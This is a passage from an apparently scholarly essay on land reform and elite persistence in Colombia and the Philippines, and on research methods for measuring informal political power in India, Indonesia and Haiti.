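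Democracies usually closed the gap, especially where peasants belonged to the governing coalition and legislative opponents could not block reform. Both kinds of regime closed it when a debt crisis forced them into structural adjustment, the market reforms that lenders require. Mexico fits this pattern. In 1992, a decade after its debt crisis and with the same party still in power, it changed its constitution to let ejido members obtain individual titles.

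Albertus found that the regimes best able to take land from an elite were also the most likely to keep the new owners dependent on the state. Elected governments took less land but more often gave peasants rights they could use without officials' favour.

### Public land in Colombia

Colombia distributed land on a large scale but left its big estates mostly alone. *The Paradox of Land Reform, Inequality and Development in Colombia* (Faguet, Sánchez and Villaveces, 2017) reports that the state granted nearly 23 million hectares, a fifth of the country, in more than 565,000 plots between 1901 and 2012. Less than half of one percent of that land came from large landlords. The rest was mainly vacant public land, which landless or poor farmers could claim if they had occupied it for some years.

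Colombia strengthened squatters' rights in 1936, and a 1961 law raised land grants from about 90,000 to 600,000 hectares a year. In 1994 the country added negotiated purchase, with subsidised loans for poor buyers. Yet its Gini coefficient for land was 86 out of 100 in 2009, among the highest in the world. This is partly because not all the land went to smallholders. Grants of more than 500 hectares made up 36 percent of the area the state distributed after 1961.

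Faguet and colleagues asked why land reform had done so little for rural poverty. For their main estimates, they compared each of about 815 municipalities with itself over time. They measured the strength of the landed elite by the amount of land per person in farms of at least 500 hectares in 1960, before the main reform began.

Governments may have granted more land in poorer places, which would make the grants look harmful. The economists therefore replace each municipality's actual grants with a prediction, dividing the national total for each year among municipalities in proportion to their remaining eligible area. If the state granted 600,000 hectares in a year, a municipality with a thousandth of the eligible area counts as receiving 600 hectares, whatever it actually received.

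On average, an increase in land distribution of one standard deviation (a typical difference) lowered an index of unmet basic needs by 5.6 points out of 100. The index covers problems such as poor housing, lack of clean water and missed schooling. Large estates reduced this gain. A one-standard-deviation increase in the combined measure of land distribution and large estates raised the index by 3.3 points, offsetting 59 percent of the improvement, or about half in the version with the fullest controls.

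The effects varied widely around the averages. Land distribution improved living conditions in most municipalities, which had no strong landed elite. In the tenth of municipalities where large estates were most concentrated, the estates cancelled 136 percent of the benefit, so further land distribution made living conditions worse. In the next tenth, they cancelled 85 percent.

Some of the other claims are weaker. Faguet and colleagues report that large estates cancelled 83 percent of the increase in average farm size, but that figure treats logarithms as hectares. Their coefficients imply about a third. They also conclude that land inequality rose where elites were strong, but their estimates show that it fell even in the tenth of places where land was most concentrated. It fell there by about half as much as it would have without the large estates.

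The study also can't fully separate the effect of large estates from the effects of what tended to accompany them, such as paramilitary violence, which was common in some cattle-ranching regions. The economists leave violence out of their estimates because land distribution may have affected it, so some of the apparent effect of landowners could be an effect of war.

### How local government carried the effect

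Giving a peasant a plot should not make his neighbours' water supply worse, so Faguet and colleagues look at what local governments did to explain such results. Land distribution reduced the share of people without adequate water, sanitation or electricity and the share missing school, but large estates weakened both effects. They did not weaken the effect on overcrowding, which depends less on public services, although they did weaken the improvement in housing materials.

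Large landowners have reason to resist schools, as planters in the American South did, because education raises farmworkers' wages faster than it raises their output. South Korea's land reform shows what can happen when such owners lose their land. The number of family farms rose from 349,000 to 1.8 million between 1949 and 1950, and education's share of the public budget grew from 8 to 15 percent in the following years.

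Municipal budgets provide only weak evidence for the same conclusion. Agriculture took a larger share of spending where more land was available for distribution, though less so where there were large estates. However, a 2.7-fold increase in land distribution was associated with an increase of less than 0.2 percentage points in agriculture's share. The data also only compare municipalities with one another, so they can't show whether budgets changed after the land grants.

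Elections may be a more important channel. In the published version of *The perversion of public land distribution by landed elites* (2020), Faguet, Sanchez and Villaveces find that land distribution raised turnout, made local politics more competitive and increased public services. Landed elites worked against these gains through patron-client ties, in which a powerful person exchanges jobs, protection or favours for political support. A farmer with his own plot can refuse such an exchange more easily than a labourer who needs a landowner's goodwill.

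Large landowners do not always harm local development. In Cundinamarca, the region around Bogotá, municipalities that had more unequal landholding in the nineteenth century are more developed today. Faguet and colleagues attribute this to landowners who held local or national office and brought public investment to their home areas. Vargas (2016), in *Rural Property Tax Revenue in the Face of Economic Concentration*, finds that Colombian municipalities raised more property tax where either landed wealth or political office was concentrated, but did worse where both were.

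The Colombian results fit capture better than offset because, as with the English relief boards, nobody measured whether landowners increased their efforts after the reform. The landowners kept their land, so the study tests whether new smallholders can counterbalance an elite. The Peruvian case shows what happens when the elite loses its estates.

### Colombia's reform after 2022

Gustavo Petro, Colombia's first left-wing president, took office in 2022 and relied mainly on buying land. *Fracasó reforma agraria* (Sanchez, 2026) reports official figures showing that, by June 2026, his government had bought 95,665 hectares for the national land fund, against a target of 1.5 million. The government had also given formal title to 1.5 million hectares, 38 percent of its target. The land agency had 9.03 trillion pesos to spend between 2023 and 2026, nearly seven times as much as under the previous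 government.

The outgoing government claimed much more. In *Compramos 442.000 hectáreas de forma directa y 24.000 fueron donaciones* (Murcia, 2026), its agriculture minister said it had bought 442,000 hectares and received 24,000 as donations. *Gobierno presenta balance de la Reforma Agraria* (Rosero, 2026) reports the ministry's count of more than 350,000 hectares delivered. These figures may count land at different stages, from payment to registration. Even the largest total is less than 1 percent of Colombia's 60 million hectares of private land, so the programme could not have displaced the landed elite as a whole.

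Petro met Albertus's first condition, since his supporters were not landowners. He did not meet the second, since he governed with an independent Congress and courts, and for only four years. In August 2026, Colombia's new agrarian courts had a structure but still had no law setting their powers and procedures, according to *Tierra sin certeza jurídica* (Semana, 2026). Three weeks before leaving office, the government issued a decree allowing the land agency to intervene in rural properties (Valencia Ríos, *¿En riesgo la propiedad privada?*, 2026), which left the next government to decide how to use it.

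Some opponents of land reform acted without waiting for the law to change. Alsema (2026), in *Colombia's land agency claims elections triggered surge in land theft*, reports that the agency's director filed criminal complaints over at least eight attempts to take land from beneficiaries. The director said armed men linked to drug traffickers and paramilitary commanders had threatened families on six plots. The agency had an interest in defending its programme, and eight cases are few. But the armed intimidation he described resembles the paramilitary attacks that followed narrow left-wing victories in mayoral elections.

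Abelardo de la Espriella's right-wing government took office in August 2026. Pulzo's *'Libro de la Verdad' de De la Espriella ataca reforma bandera* (2026) describes a government report attacking the reform, and Semana's *Gobierno pone la lupa en la Agencia Nacional de Tierras* (2026) reports that by October the government was reviewing the land agency's spending. Later that month, Senator Iván Cepeda led a Senate debate on the agriculture minister's record. El Espectador's *Acusan a Minagricultura de realizar una contrarreforma agraria* (2026) reports the accusation that the ministry was carrying out an agrarian counter-reform.

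Beneficiaries without secure title are most at risk when the government changes. Pulzo's *El más grande terrateniente de Colombia* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the national comptroller questioned the agency's purchase of 537 plots whose ownership it had not registered. Families farming such plots no longer depend on a landlord, but they do depend on whoever controls the agency.

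## Whether agrarian reform displaced Philippine landowners

Peru's generals closed Congress before they took the big estates. The Philippines left its 1988 land reform to an elected Congress in which old political families held most of the seats. The country's 1987 constitution also set term limits for politicians, so these families risked losing both their land and their seats.

Ferdinand Marcos, who declared martial law in 1972, limited his land reform to rice and corn farms, which left out the sugar estates. After an uprising removed him in 1986, Corazon Aquino became president and could make law by decree until a new Congress met in July 1987. Five days before it met, she ordered a reform of all farmland but left Congress to decide how much owners could keep. In *Cacique Democracy in the Philippines* (1988), the political scientist Benedict Anderson cites a count showing that 130 of the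 new House's 200 elected members belonged to traditional political families and another 39 were related to them.

### What the 1988 law let owners keep

The *Comprehensive Agrarian Reform Law of 1988* (Congress of the Philippines, 1988) allowed an owner to keep 5 hectares. Each child aged 15 or over who farmed or managed the land could receive 3 more. A landowner with three such children could keep 14 hectares in the family, while a landless farmer could receive at most 3.

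The law gave the government ten years to finish the reform. It exempted school and church sites, military land and most steep slopes, and gave commercial farms, such as fruit farms and rubber plantations, a ten-year delay. *The Comprehensive Agrarian Reform Program After 30 Years* (Ballesteros, Ancheta and Ramos, 2018) explains that land zoned by local governments for housing or industry before June 1988 was also exempt, even if it still grew crops. Owners could later apply to convert other land to non-farm use. The owner of Hacienda Vicenta applied three years after officials named about 30 farmworkers as beneficiaries, according to the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ).

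Philippine landowners received much better terms than those in Peru, whose bonds lost their value to inflation. The state-owned Land Bank paid for the land, and owners who thought the price too low could go to court. Those who offered land voluntarily got a larger share of the payment in cash. When the government took land compulsorily under the 1988 law, the bank paid an average of about 56,000 pesos a hectare. Beneficiaries had to repay the bank over thirty years at 6 percent interest, or roughly 4,100 pesos a year for a hectare at that price.

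Companies that owned farmland could also give their workers shares instead of land. The workers' portion of the shares had to match the farmland's portion of the company's assets. If land made up a third of the assets, the workers got a third of the shares, and the old owners could still outvote them on how to use all of the land.

### Hacienda Luisita

The best-known company to choose this option belonged to the president's family. Her father, Jose Cojuangco Sr., bought Hacienda Luisita, a 6,443-hectare sugar estate north of Manila, in 1957. The central bank helped his company get a dollar loan, and a state pension fund lent it 5.9 million pesos on condition that it sell land at cost to any tenants. The owners later said the estate had no tenants.

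The Supreme Court's July 2011 ruling in *Hacienda Luisita, Incorporated vs. Presidential Agrarian Reform Council* recounts what followed. Marcos's government sued for the land in 1980 and won. Many saw the case as a message to the family of his rival Benigno Aquino Jr., Corazon Aquino's husband. The owners appealed. In March 1988, when Corazon Aquino was in office, government lawyers asked to drop the case, and the appeals court agreed on condition that the company get a share plan approved.

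The family moved 4,916 hectares into a new company and valued the land at 40,000 pesos a hectare. At that price, the land made up 33.3 percent of the company's assets, so the workers were due 33.3 percent of the shares. At just over 80,000 pesos a hectare, the land would have made up more than half of the assets, and the workers would have been due a majority. In the late 1990s, after officials had approved 500 hectares for industrial use, buyers paid 2.5 million pesos a hectare. This doesn't prove that the first valuation was too low, because industrial land is worth far more than cane fields and prices had risen.

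Workers approved the plan in October 1989, when 5,117 of the 5,315 who voted chose shares and 132 chose land. The shares were free, whereas land would have required thirty years of payments. But the voters also depended on the company for work.

The workers' benefits were worth less than they sounded. The company handed over the shares in yearly portions over thirty years, according to how many days each person had worked. Anyone who worked fewer than 37 days in a year got none for that year, and the company decided how much work there was. It also gave shares to people it hired later, so by 2010 there were 10,502 workers sharing what should have gone to the original 6,296. The plan also promised workers 3 percent of gross sales. The company reported paying 150 million pesos of this between 1989 and 2005, or about 1,500 pesos a year for each original worker.

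Workers petitioned against the plan in 2003. The next year soldiers and police retook the gate of the estate's sugar mill during a strike, and seven workers died. In December 2005 the Presidential Agrarian Reform Council, which had approved the plan, revoked it and ordered the government to take the land. The country's president chairs the council, and by then that was Gloria Arroyo. Corazon Aquino had publicly asked her to resign five months earlier, so a quarrel within the political elite may have helped the farmworkers.

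The Supreme Court suspended the order in 2006 and did not rule until July 2011, when it upheld the revocation on fairly narrow grounds. The company had not given each original worker an equal number of shares within three months, as required, and had not proved that every family got the house plot it was due. The Court rejected the argument that the plan was invalid because workers were still poor. It also let the original workers choose between land and shares.

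In November 2011 the Supreme Court withdrew that choice, because workers with a third of the shares could never control the land. PCIJ (2012) put the Cojuangco clan's stake at 66.7 percent. The Court also based the company's compensation on the land's 1989 value, which reduced the amount farmworkers would have to repay.

Corazon Aquino's son, Benigno Aquino III, was president at the time. Three weeks after the November ruling, his allies in the House impeached the chief justice, Renato Corona, who called the impeachment revenge for Luisita. The Senate removed Corona in 2012 for failing to declare his assets. But the Court made the land order final during his trial, and Aquino's government carried it out.

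### What the farmworkers did with the land

In late 2013, officials began handing out titles to plots of 0.66 hectares. The Inquirer's *6,212 Luisita farmworkers get copies of land title certificates* reports that the titles covered 4,099 hectares. In December 2018, thirty years after the law passed, the last 117 farmworkers received theirs, according to the Inquirer's *Luisita land reform completed* (2018).

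The Court had also ordered the company to share with the farmworkers what remained, after legitimate business expenses, of the 1.33 billion pesos it had earned by selling land for industry and a motorway. Two of the auditors put those expenses above the entire proceeds, and in 2018 the Court declared that the company had fully complied. The farmworkers therefore got only the 3 percent of the sales that the company had already paid them.

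Many beneficiaries did not farm their plots for long. In 2017 the agrarian reform department checked on 5,031 of the 6,212. The Inquirer's *Agrarian reform failed in Luisita, says DAR chief* reports that 2,800 had leased or mortgaged their plots and 600 had sold them, although the law banned this for ten years. Many said they hadn't known about the ban. They had needed money for sick relatives, or for seeds and tools.

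The Cojuangcos lost most of the farmland but kept the company's other assets and the proceeds of the earlier sales. The farmworkers gained something too, since anyone who rents out a plot receives rent and can take the land back later. But receiving a small plot without money to plant it did not make most of them independent farmers.

### How much land changed hands

Congress extended the national programme by ten years in 1998 and by another five in 2009, when it also ended the share option. By 2016 the government had distributed 4.74 million hectares. Ballesteros and colleagues compiled figures on how much of this land came from private owners.

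| Source of the land | Million hectares |
|---|---|
| Government land, including settlements and estates bought earlier | 2.12 |
| Private: direct deals between owners and recipients | 0.84 |
| Private: owners' offers to sell to the state | 0.65 |
| Private: rice and corn land under Marcos's 1972 decree | 0.59 |
| Private: compulsory acquisition under the 1988 law | 0.37 |
| Private: land that state banks had foreclosed on or owned | 0.17 |

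Critics object most to the direct deals. In 2000 the agrarian reform department estimated that up to 70 percent of them did not transfer land to legitimate beneficiaries. Some owners had listed their own children as beneficiaries, and some had listed people who didn't know they were supposed to own anything. If 70 percent of the land in direct deals across the whole programme never reached legitimate beneficiaries, about 0.59 million hectares should be subtracted from the private total, leaving about 2 million.

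The government also fell short in the 24 provinces where it had planned to concentrate, reaching only 68 percent of its target there while exceeding its target elsewhere. Much of the remaining land was in the sugar provinces of Negros. Between July 2010 and April 2016, officials also ordered the cancellation of 1,025 beneficiaries' titles, 827 of them in favour of the former owners.

Ballesteros and colleagues nevertheless call the results substantial. The programme reached about 2.8 million people, and they estimate that it covered more than half of farming households. Saturnino Borras, a scholar who helped expose the false transfers, argues that organised peasants did win land from owners who resisted, where the peasants had allies inside the government.

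The figures support this more favourable view even without the direct deals. The Land Bank financed the transfer of nearly 1.8 million hectares of private land, whereas Colombia took less than 115,000 hectares from large landlords in more than a century. The Philippine reform left many owners with land or money, but it did more than settle people on public land.

A later law helped the beneficiaries without taking anything more from landowners. In July 2023 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the dictator's son, signed the New Agrarian Emancipation Act, which cancelled 57.6 billion pesos of debt owed by about 610,000 beneficiaries on 1.17 million hectares. They had owed nearly all of it to the state. Beneficiaries could no longer lose their farms over missed payments, but the law did not help people who still had no land.

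Many beneficiaries also lacked a title of their own. The government had distributed 46 percent of the land under collective titles, partly to avoid the delay of surveying each plot. In 2020 the World Bank agreed to fund a project to divide such land into individual farms.

### How families got around term limits

The 1987 constitution limits House members, governors and mayors to three consecutive three-year terms. The limits apply to individuals rather than families, so a governor who has served nine years can run for Congress while his wife runs for governor, and the two can later swap offices. The constitution also says the state shall prohibit political dynasties, but leaves Congress to define them.

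Querubin (2012), in *Political Reform and Elite Persistence*, tests whether term limits weakened the families that held congressional seats and governorships. He finds no significant fall in a family's chance of staying in power. Relatives replaced the incumbents who had to leave, and those incumbents ran for other posts. The limits also discouraged strong challengers from running early, because they could wait until the incumbent had to step down.

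An example with invented numbers shows how this could cancel the reform. Suppose that without term limits a family has an 80 percent chance of winning each election, and so a 51 percent chance of winning three in a row. With term limits, challengers hold back until the third election, when the incumbent can't run. The family has a 90 percent chance of winning each of the first two elections, and a relative has a 60 percent chance of winning the third. The family's chance of winning all three is 49 percent, almost the same as without limits.

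Querubin (2016), in *Family and Politics*, compares candidates who narrowly won with candidates who narrowly lost, to separate the effect of holding office from other reasons a family might stay in office, such as wealth or talent. The narrow winners were several times as likely to have a relative in office later, which suggests that winning office helps to create a dynasty. But members of political families win even very close races slightly more often than chance would predict, so the two groups may not have been fully alike.

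Querubin reports that more than half of elected congressmen and governors had a relative who had held elected office. Researchers at Ateneo de Manila University later found that "fat" dynasties, families with several members in office at once, held 57 percent of governorships in 2004 and 80 percent in 2019. After the May 2025 elections, four pairs of siblings held eight of the Senate's 24 seats. That December, Marcos asked Congress to prioritize a general ban on dynasties, which it had still not passed.

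### Whether land or office was the firmer base

Political office was probably a more secure source of power for these families than land. The government took land from many owners against their will, and the Cojuangcos lost most of their farmland while a member of the family was president. Term limits moved politicians from one post to another but didn't weaken their families' hold on power.

Wealth does not fully explain why political families win either. Filipinos carry their mother's maiden name as a middle name, which let Cruz, Labonne and Querubin map family ties among some 20 million people. Candidates who were more central in these networks won more votes, an effect separate from wealth, membership of the historical elite and earlier electoral success. A family that lost its estate could still have hundreds of relatives by marriage to bring in votes.

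Landowning families also used political office to protect their land, and owning land helped them keep political power. The Cojuangcos kept Luisita for a quarter of a century after the reform began, largely because Aquino's government dropped the lawsuit and approved the share plan. Both decisions relied on formal powers, so the case fits the idea that elites survive through favourable rules better than the idea that they make up for lost office with money or force. Ballesteros and colleagues note that local politicians, who often come from landed families or depend on big landowners at elections, can influence which land the government includes in the reform and who receives it.

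The comparison is still uneven, because the land law was much more ambitious than the term limits. Congress limited how much land a family could keep but not how many of its members could hold office. A strict ban on relatives succeeding one another might have weakened dynasties more than land reform weakened landlords. It would also help to know whether politicians who were forced to give up their estates later lost more elections than similar politicians who kept theirs.

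At Luisita, some people may even have gained control of redistributed land through political office. When the agrarian reform secretary announced the results of the 2017 check, he blamed "local politicians" as well as professional renters for taking over the farmworkers' plots.

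## How researchers detect power that formal rules do not show

The charge that politicians took over farmworkers' plots at Hacienda Luisita rests on one official's word. Evidence of de facto power is often no better, because people who pay bribes hide them, and a landlord whose tenants already fear him may not need to do anything. Researchers can try to infer power from results instead, but low wages after a reform do not by themselves prove that the landowners were still powerful.

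The reasoning is circular if researchers infer a group's power from low wages and then use that power to explain the low wages. Poor soil, a lack of other jobs or voters with other priorities could also have kept wages low. The offset model can be misused in the same way, because nobody can directly observe φ, the influence each unit of money buys. Anyone who chooses φ after seeing the outcome can make the model fit. A test needs a measure of power that doesn't come from the outcome, such as how much land a group owns, and a prediction that could fail.

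### An older dispute over method

American scholars argued about how to detect informal power in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly by studying cities. In *Community Power Structure* (1953), the sociologist Floyd Hunter identified Atlanta's leaders by reputation. He gathered lists of prominent people, asked a panel of well-informed residents to choose the most influential, and interviewed many of those they chose. He concluded that a small circle, mainly businessmen, settled the city's important policies before elected officials acted on them.

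The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that reputations reflect what people believe about power, which may be wrong. He argued that a group rules only if it regularly gets its way when others want something different. In *Who Governs?* (1961), he traced who had proposed, opposed and blocked decisions in New Haven on redevelopment, schools and party nominations. Leading businessmen took part in redevelopment but had little to do with schools or nominations. Apart from the mayor, few people had much influence in more than one area.

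In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that an elite may be strong enough to keep an issue from ever coming up for decision. A record of decisions omits every such issue. But most issues that never come up are ones nobody cares about, so an issue's absence alone is little evidence that an elite suppressed it. To address this problem, Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, did not pass one until 1962. Crenson found little sign that the company had campaigned against a law, and thought its reputation for power had been enough to delay one.

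Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that they have no grievance to raise. The claim is hard to test because someone has to decide what contented people would want if nobody had influenced them. Lukes proposed watching how people behave when control loosens. He pointed to low-caste Indians who converted to other religions in large numbers, which suggests they had never fully accepted their place.

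More recent studies follow similar logic. They look for places or moments that differ in one source of power but are otherwise as alike as possible.

### Indian villages with different landowners

Village councils in Maharashtra all work under the same election law, but the caste that owns most of the land varies from village to village. *Clientelism in Indian Villages* (Anderson, Francois and Kotwal, 2015) uses this variation to study the power of landowners from the Maratha caste, whose dominance fits the idea of a captured democracy. The researchers surveyed about 9,000 households in 300 villages. *One Kind of Democracy* (Anderson, Francois and colleagues, 2015) summarises how villages with Maratha landowners differ from the rest.

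| Outcome | Where Marathas are the main landowners |
|---|---|
| Chance of a Maratha council head | 22 percentage points higher |
| Daily farm wages | 8 to 10 percent lower |
| Value of the monsoon crop | Over 7,000 rupees an acre higher |
| Public employment scheme in operation | About 8 percent less common |
| Household gave money or labour to village projects | 18 percentage points more likely |

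The figure for council heads already accounts for how many Marathas live in each village, so Marathas voting for one another doesn't fully explain it.

Anderson and colleagues attribute the pattern to clientelism. A landlord lends a worker money for a wedding, gets a sick relative into hospital or helps after a bad harvest, and in return the worker votes for him or his candidate. Landowners who control the council can then keep out the employment scheme, which would give workers another source of income and push wages up. The scheme operated in only a fifth of the villages, even though the central and state governments paid for it.

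Dahl's method would probably miss this. Villagers usually hear about government programmes from their council leaders, and in many areas few people knew the scheme existed. If nobody asks for it, the council never has to vote it down.

The economists also tested other explanations. Villages with Maratha landowners don't have more public services or more state money, as they should if those landowners were simply better leaders. People there also trust each other more and are less likely to expect large landowners to cheat them, whereas trust should be lower if landowners ruled by setting the poor against one another.

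That trust raises Lukes's problem again, since it could reflect real harmony or preferences that the landowners have shaped. But the bargain can make sense even to a worker who sees it clearly. The landlord's help goes to him personally, while higher wages under a different council would go to every worker, regardless of how each had voted. Each worker can therefore gain by trading his vote even if workers as a group lose, which is Olson's collective action problem again. A secret ballot gives limited protection because a typical village has only about 400 households in five or six wards, so a landlord can judge from the result how a group of 70 or 80 households voted.

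The study's main weakness is that nobody assigned land to castes at random. Soil and climate are similar in the two groups of villages, but the places where Marathas acquired most of the land may have differed in some way the survey did not measure. It also infers the exchange of votes from who owns land and who gives help.

Bhattacharya, Kar and Nandi (2023), in *Asymmetric networks, clientelism and their impacts*, map such ties more directly. They asked rural Indian households about their relations with others in several areas of life, and separated mutual ties from those in which one household depends on another. One-sided ties, unlike mutual ones, increased a household's access to public employment, and the evidence suggested that patrons were the reason. In Maharashtra, patrons seem to have kept a similar employment scheme out. Because patrons who control access can either provide public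 jobs or block them, the number of these jobs in a village is a poor measure of its landowners' power.

### Changing the rules or following the people

Researchers can also hold resources roughly constant and study a change in the rules, as studies of neighbouring counties on Southern state borders did with voting laws. Another case is Maharashtra, where the law reserves the post of council head in randomly chosen villages for groups that exclude Marathas. Maratha landowners there keep their fields but can't hold the office. In villages without a reservation, Maratha landownership raises the chance of a Maratha head by 40 percentage points.

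Anderson and Francois find that village government in Maharashtra improved dramatically under reservations. If landowners could fully make up for losing an office, village government should not have changed. Some landowners get around the rule by putting up a candidate from a permitted caste who acts for them, but the improvement suggests that this gives them less power than holding the office themselves.

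This approach measures a rule's effect and treats whatever the rule does not explain as de facto power. When a new rule changes nothing, the elite may have offset it, but officials may also have ignored it, or the new voters may have wanted the same policies as the old ones.

Finding out who gained from a rule helps narrow down who might have been behind it. Naidu combined the rise in Southern land values with the departure of Black workers in a model of the farm economy. He estimated that disenfranchisement cost Black workers at least 15 percent of their annual income, while landowners gained 12 percent and poor whites benefited little. This shows that landowners had a strong motive to support the laws, but not that they brought the laws about, since people can gain from decisions they had no part in.

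Other studies follow individuals through a change of regime. If the same people return to influence after losing their wealth, something other than that wealth must have sustained them. The quality of such a study depends on how accurately it matches people across records. In comparing six American states, Bellani and colleagues traced legislators to census entries by hand. They then used a program to compare the legislators' names with committee lists and score each possible match. They kept only unique matches that scored at least 0.90, and got similar results with a different procedure.

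Strict matching avoids false links but loses people with common names or misspelled records, whose careers may have differed from everyone else's. Linked records show that someone held a post, but not whether he used it for himself or for a richer man who stayed at home.

### The price of a president's friendship

In Indonesia under President Suharto, companies close to his family had a reputation for receiving favours. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), the economist Raymond Fisman tried to estimate what these favours were worth. Profits are a poor measure of their value, because a firm may spend whatever it gains from favours on keeping them. In Fisman's sample, the firms closest to Suharto earned a 5 percent return on their assets, the same as the average firm.

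Fisman used share prices instead. Between 1995 and 1997, rumours about Suharto's health reached the Jakarta stock exchange six times. Such rumours make investors doubt how long political favours will last, but give them no new information about a firm's factories or customers. If connections are valuable, the shares of well-connected firms should fall further than those of other firms.

A Jakarta consulting firm had rated the 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 by how much their profits depended on political connections. The groups owned 79 listed companies. In all six episodes, the more dependent companies did worse. The gap between the most and least dependent ranged from about 1 to 3.8 percentage points, and in three episodes it was unlikely to be due to chance.

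The gap was wider when the rumour was more alarming, which Fisman measured by how far the Jakarta market fell after allowing for movements elsewhere in Asia. For each 1 percent that the market fell, a company lost another 0.28 percentage points for every extra point on the dependence scale. Fisman then asked investment bankers how far the market would fall if Suharto died suddenly, and the most common answer was 20 percent. With a fall that large, a company would lose about 5.8 percentage points for each point on the scale, so one rated 5 would lose about 23 percentage points more than one rated 1.

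Fisman found no link between dependence and share prices in the week after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997, or after sharp falls on the American market. This suggests that well-connected firms were not just more sensitive to bad news of any kind.

The 23-point figure is much less secure than the findings from the six episodes behind it, because it extrapolates from small shocks to a very large one. Suharto's resignation in May 1998 could not show whether the figure was right, because it came amid riots and a currency collapse, investors had long expected it, and an ally succeeded him.

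Share prices also reflect what investors believe. In *Corruption Lecture 4*, Olken asks economics students whether we can learn anything from Fisman's method that we could not learn from a survey. One answer is that investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money when they are wrong. But investors can still share a mistaken view of who has influence with the president.

It is also unclear whose power the prices measure. A company whose value depends on one man's goodwill may have little power over him. Fisman's result shows that Suharto could make firms much richer, which could be true whether business controlled the government or the government controlled business.

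When a politician dies suddenly, researchers can observe how the market reacts instead of guessing. Fisman cites a study which found that the unexpected death of the American senator Henry Jackson slightly lowered the share prices of companies tied to him and slightly raised those of companies tied to his successor on a Senate committee. Faccio and Parsley (2007), in *Sudden Deaths*, extended the idea to many deaths around the world since 1973. They counted a company as connected if its headquarters were in the politician's home town, which is easy to check but a crude sign of a political tie.

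### Family ties behind Haiti's coups

By 1985, about 19 Haitian families had almost exclusive rights to import many of the country's most widely used goods. Jean-Bertrand Aristide then won the presidency with almost 70 percent of the vote. His government collected taxes and import fees more strictly, raised the minimum wage and controlled the prices of foods such as rice. The army overthrew him in September 1991, eight months after he took office.

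In *Social Origins of Dictatorships*, Naidu, Robinson and Young (2021) examine which elite families supported the coup. Each family that profited from import monopolies had a reason to leave the risk and burden to others. In their model, marriage ties help overcome this problem because contributing is less of a burden for a family when the families it has married into also contribute.

An invented example shows why a family's position matters. Suppose a family with no ties would contribute 1, and each marriage tie leads a family to add half of what the other family gives. Family A has married into families B and C, which have no tie to each other. A then contributes 4, and B and C contribute 3 each. A gives the most because it responds to both B and C, and its contribution also raises theirs. Network researchers call A more central than B or C.

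Naidu and colleagues used genealogical records of more than 64,000 people to map marriages between families. They measured participation in the coup with a list of people the US Treasury had sanctioned for supporting the military government. Among importing families, 29 percent of the tenth least central to the marriage network appeared on the list, compared with 55 percent of the most central tenth. After controlling for trade, past political and military office and other characteristics, they estimated that an average importing family had a 45 percent chance of being on the list, while a family one standard deviation more central had a 62 percent chance.

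They then asked whether the families got anything in return. A second coup removed Aristide in 2004, and an unelected government ruled until 2006. During that time, prices rose by about 1.8 percent a month more for goods imported only by families on the 1991 list than for goods imported by other families. Over the long term, that would make the first group of goods about a third more expensive. World prices for the same goods did not show this gap, and it began to close in Haiti when an elected president took office.

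This design largely avoids circularity because it measures power by marriages, many from long before the coup. The result is similar when the economists use only people born before 1925, so families can't have become central by marrying fellow conspirators. They still don't regard the link as proof of causation. Some unmeasured trait could explain it, although by one calculation that trait would have to matter 2.3 times as much as all the measured characteristics combined.

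The sanctions list is a more obvious weak point. A Haitian academic told the researchers that the criteria for inclusion were public statements, open ties to the coup's leaders, open support for anti-Aristide rebels and human rights reports. American officials may have noticed families with many relatives more easily and missed less visible families that gave the coup just as much money. The price evidence partly addresses this problem, since prices don't depend on whom officials noticed. But it covers only 18 products, and it relies on the 1991 list because no equivalent exists for 2004.

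### Asking experts

Most countries have no sanctions list or complete family tree, so comparisons across the world usually rely on expert judgement. The best-known source is the Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, which measures rules and practice separately. For example, one question in its codebook is whether any court has the legal authority to strike down unconstitutional policies, and another is how often the government complies with important high court decisions that it dislikes. Where V-Dem measures both rules and practice, its democracy indices rely mainly on the measure of practice.

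Experts answer one question that bears directly on de facto power, which is whether political power is distributed according to socioeconomic position. WeSISpedia's *Power distributed by socioeconomic position* reproduces the scale they use. A score of 0 means that wealthy people have "a virtual monopoly on political power". A score of 2 means that other people have some influence, but only on issues that matter less to the wealthy. A score of 4 means that the wealthy have no more power than anyone else.

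About 85 percent of V-Dem's experts are academics, and roughly two thirds live in the country they rate or are its nationals. According to *The V-Dem Measurement Model*, about five experts independently rate each country in each year. A statistical model then combines their ratings and estimates how uncertain the result is. If one expert rates two countries 1 and 2, and another rates them 2 and 3, they agree on the difference between the countries, so the model can treat the first expert as stricter.

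The model can correct for strictness and careless answers, but not for a mistake that all five experts share. In effect, the ratings are a more rigorous version of Hunter's method, and Dahl's objection to reputations still applies. The reasoning can also become circular again. An expert who sees that a country barely taxes its rich may conclude that the rich are powerful. A researcher who uses that rating to explain the low taxes will find a strong relationship, partly because the taxes influenced the rating. The measure is safer for describing how countries differ than for explaining policies the experts already knew about.

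### Looking for the elite's response

Of the explanations for persistence, only the offset theory requires an elite to increase its efforts after a reform. To test it, researchers would need to measure elite spending, lobbying or violence before and after a reform, and compare the change with that in places that had no reform. They would need to measure effort separately from success, because an elite can spend more and still win less often. Recorded effort may also rise only because records improve, as when a new democracy makes lobbyists register or lets newspapers report killings that a dictator's censors would have hidden. And an elite that sees the reform coming may do much of its spending beforehand, so the comparison could understate the increase.

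The Colombian study that linked narrow left-wing victories to more paramilitary attacks comes nearest to such a test. Fuller reporting under left-wing mayors probably does not explain the increase, because recorded guerrilla violence did not rise. But these elites lost an election under unchanged rules, so the study is only indirect evidence of how they would respond to a constitutional reform. It also leaves out bribes and lobbying, which may have increased too.

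Researchers have accounts of elite political spending in Haiti but no measurements of it. Naidu and colleagues cite a press report that wealthy Haitians offered soldiers and police officers up to $5,000 each to join the 1991 coup. They also cite a later history in which the most powerful families began collecting millions of dollars for the army that summer. Before the 2004 coup, one gang leader reportedly received $30,000 to turn against Aristide. The timing fits the theory, but nobody knows what these families had spent on politics before Aristide's election. Some of them had paid for an attempted coup against the dictator François Duvalier in 1968, so they were not willing to fund coups only against democratic governments.

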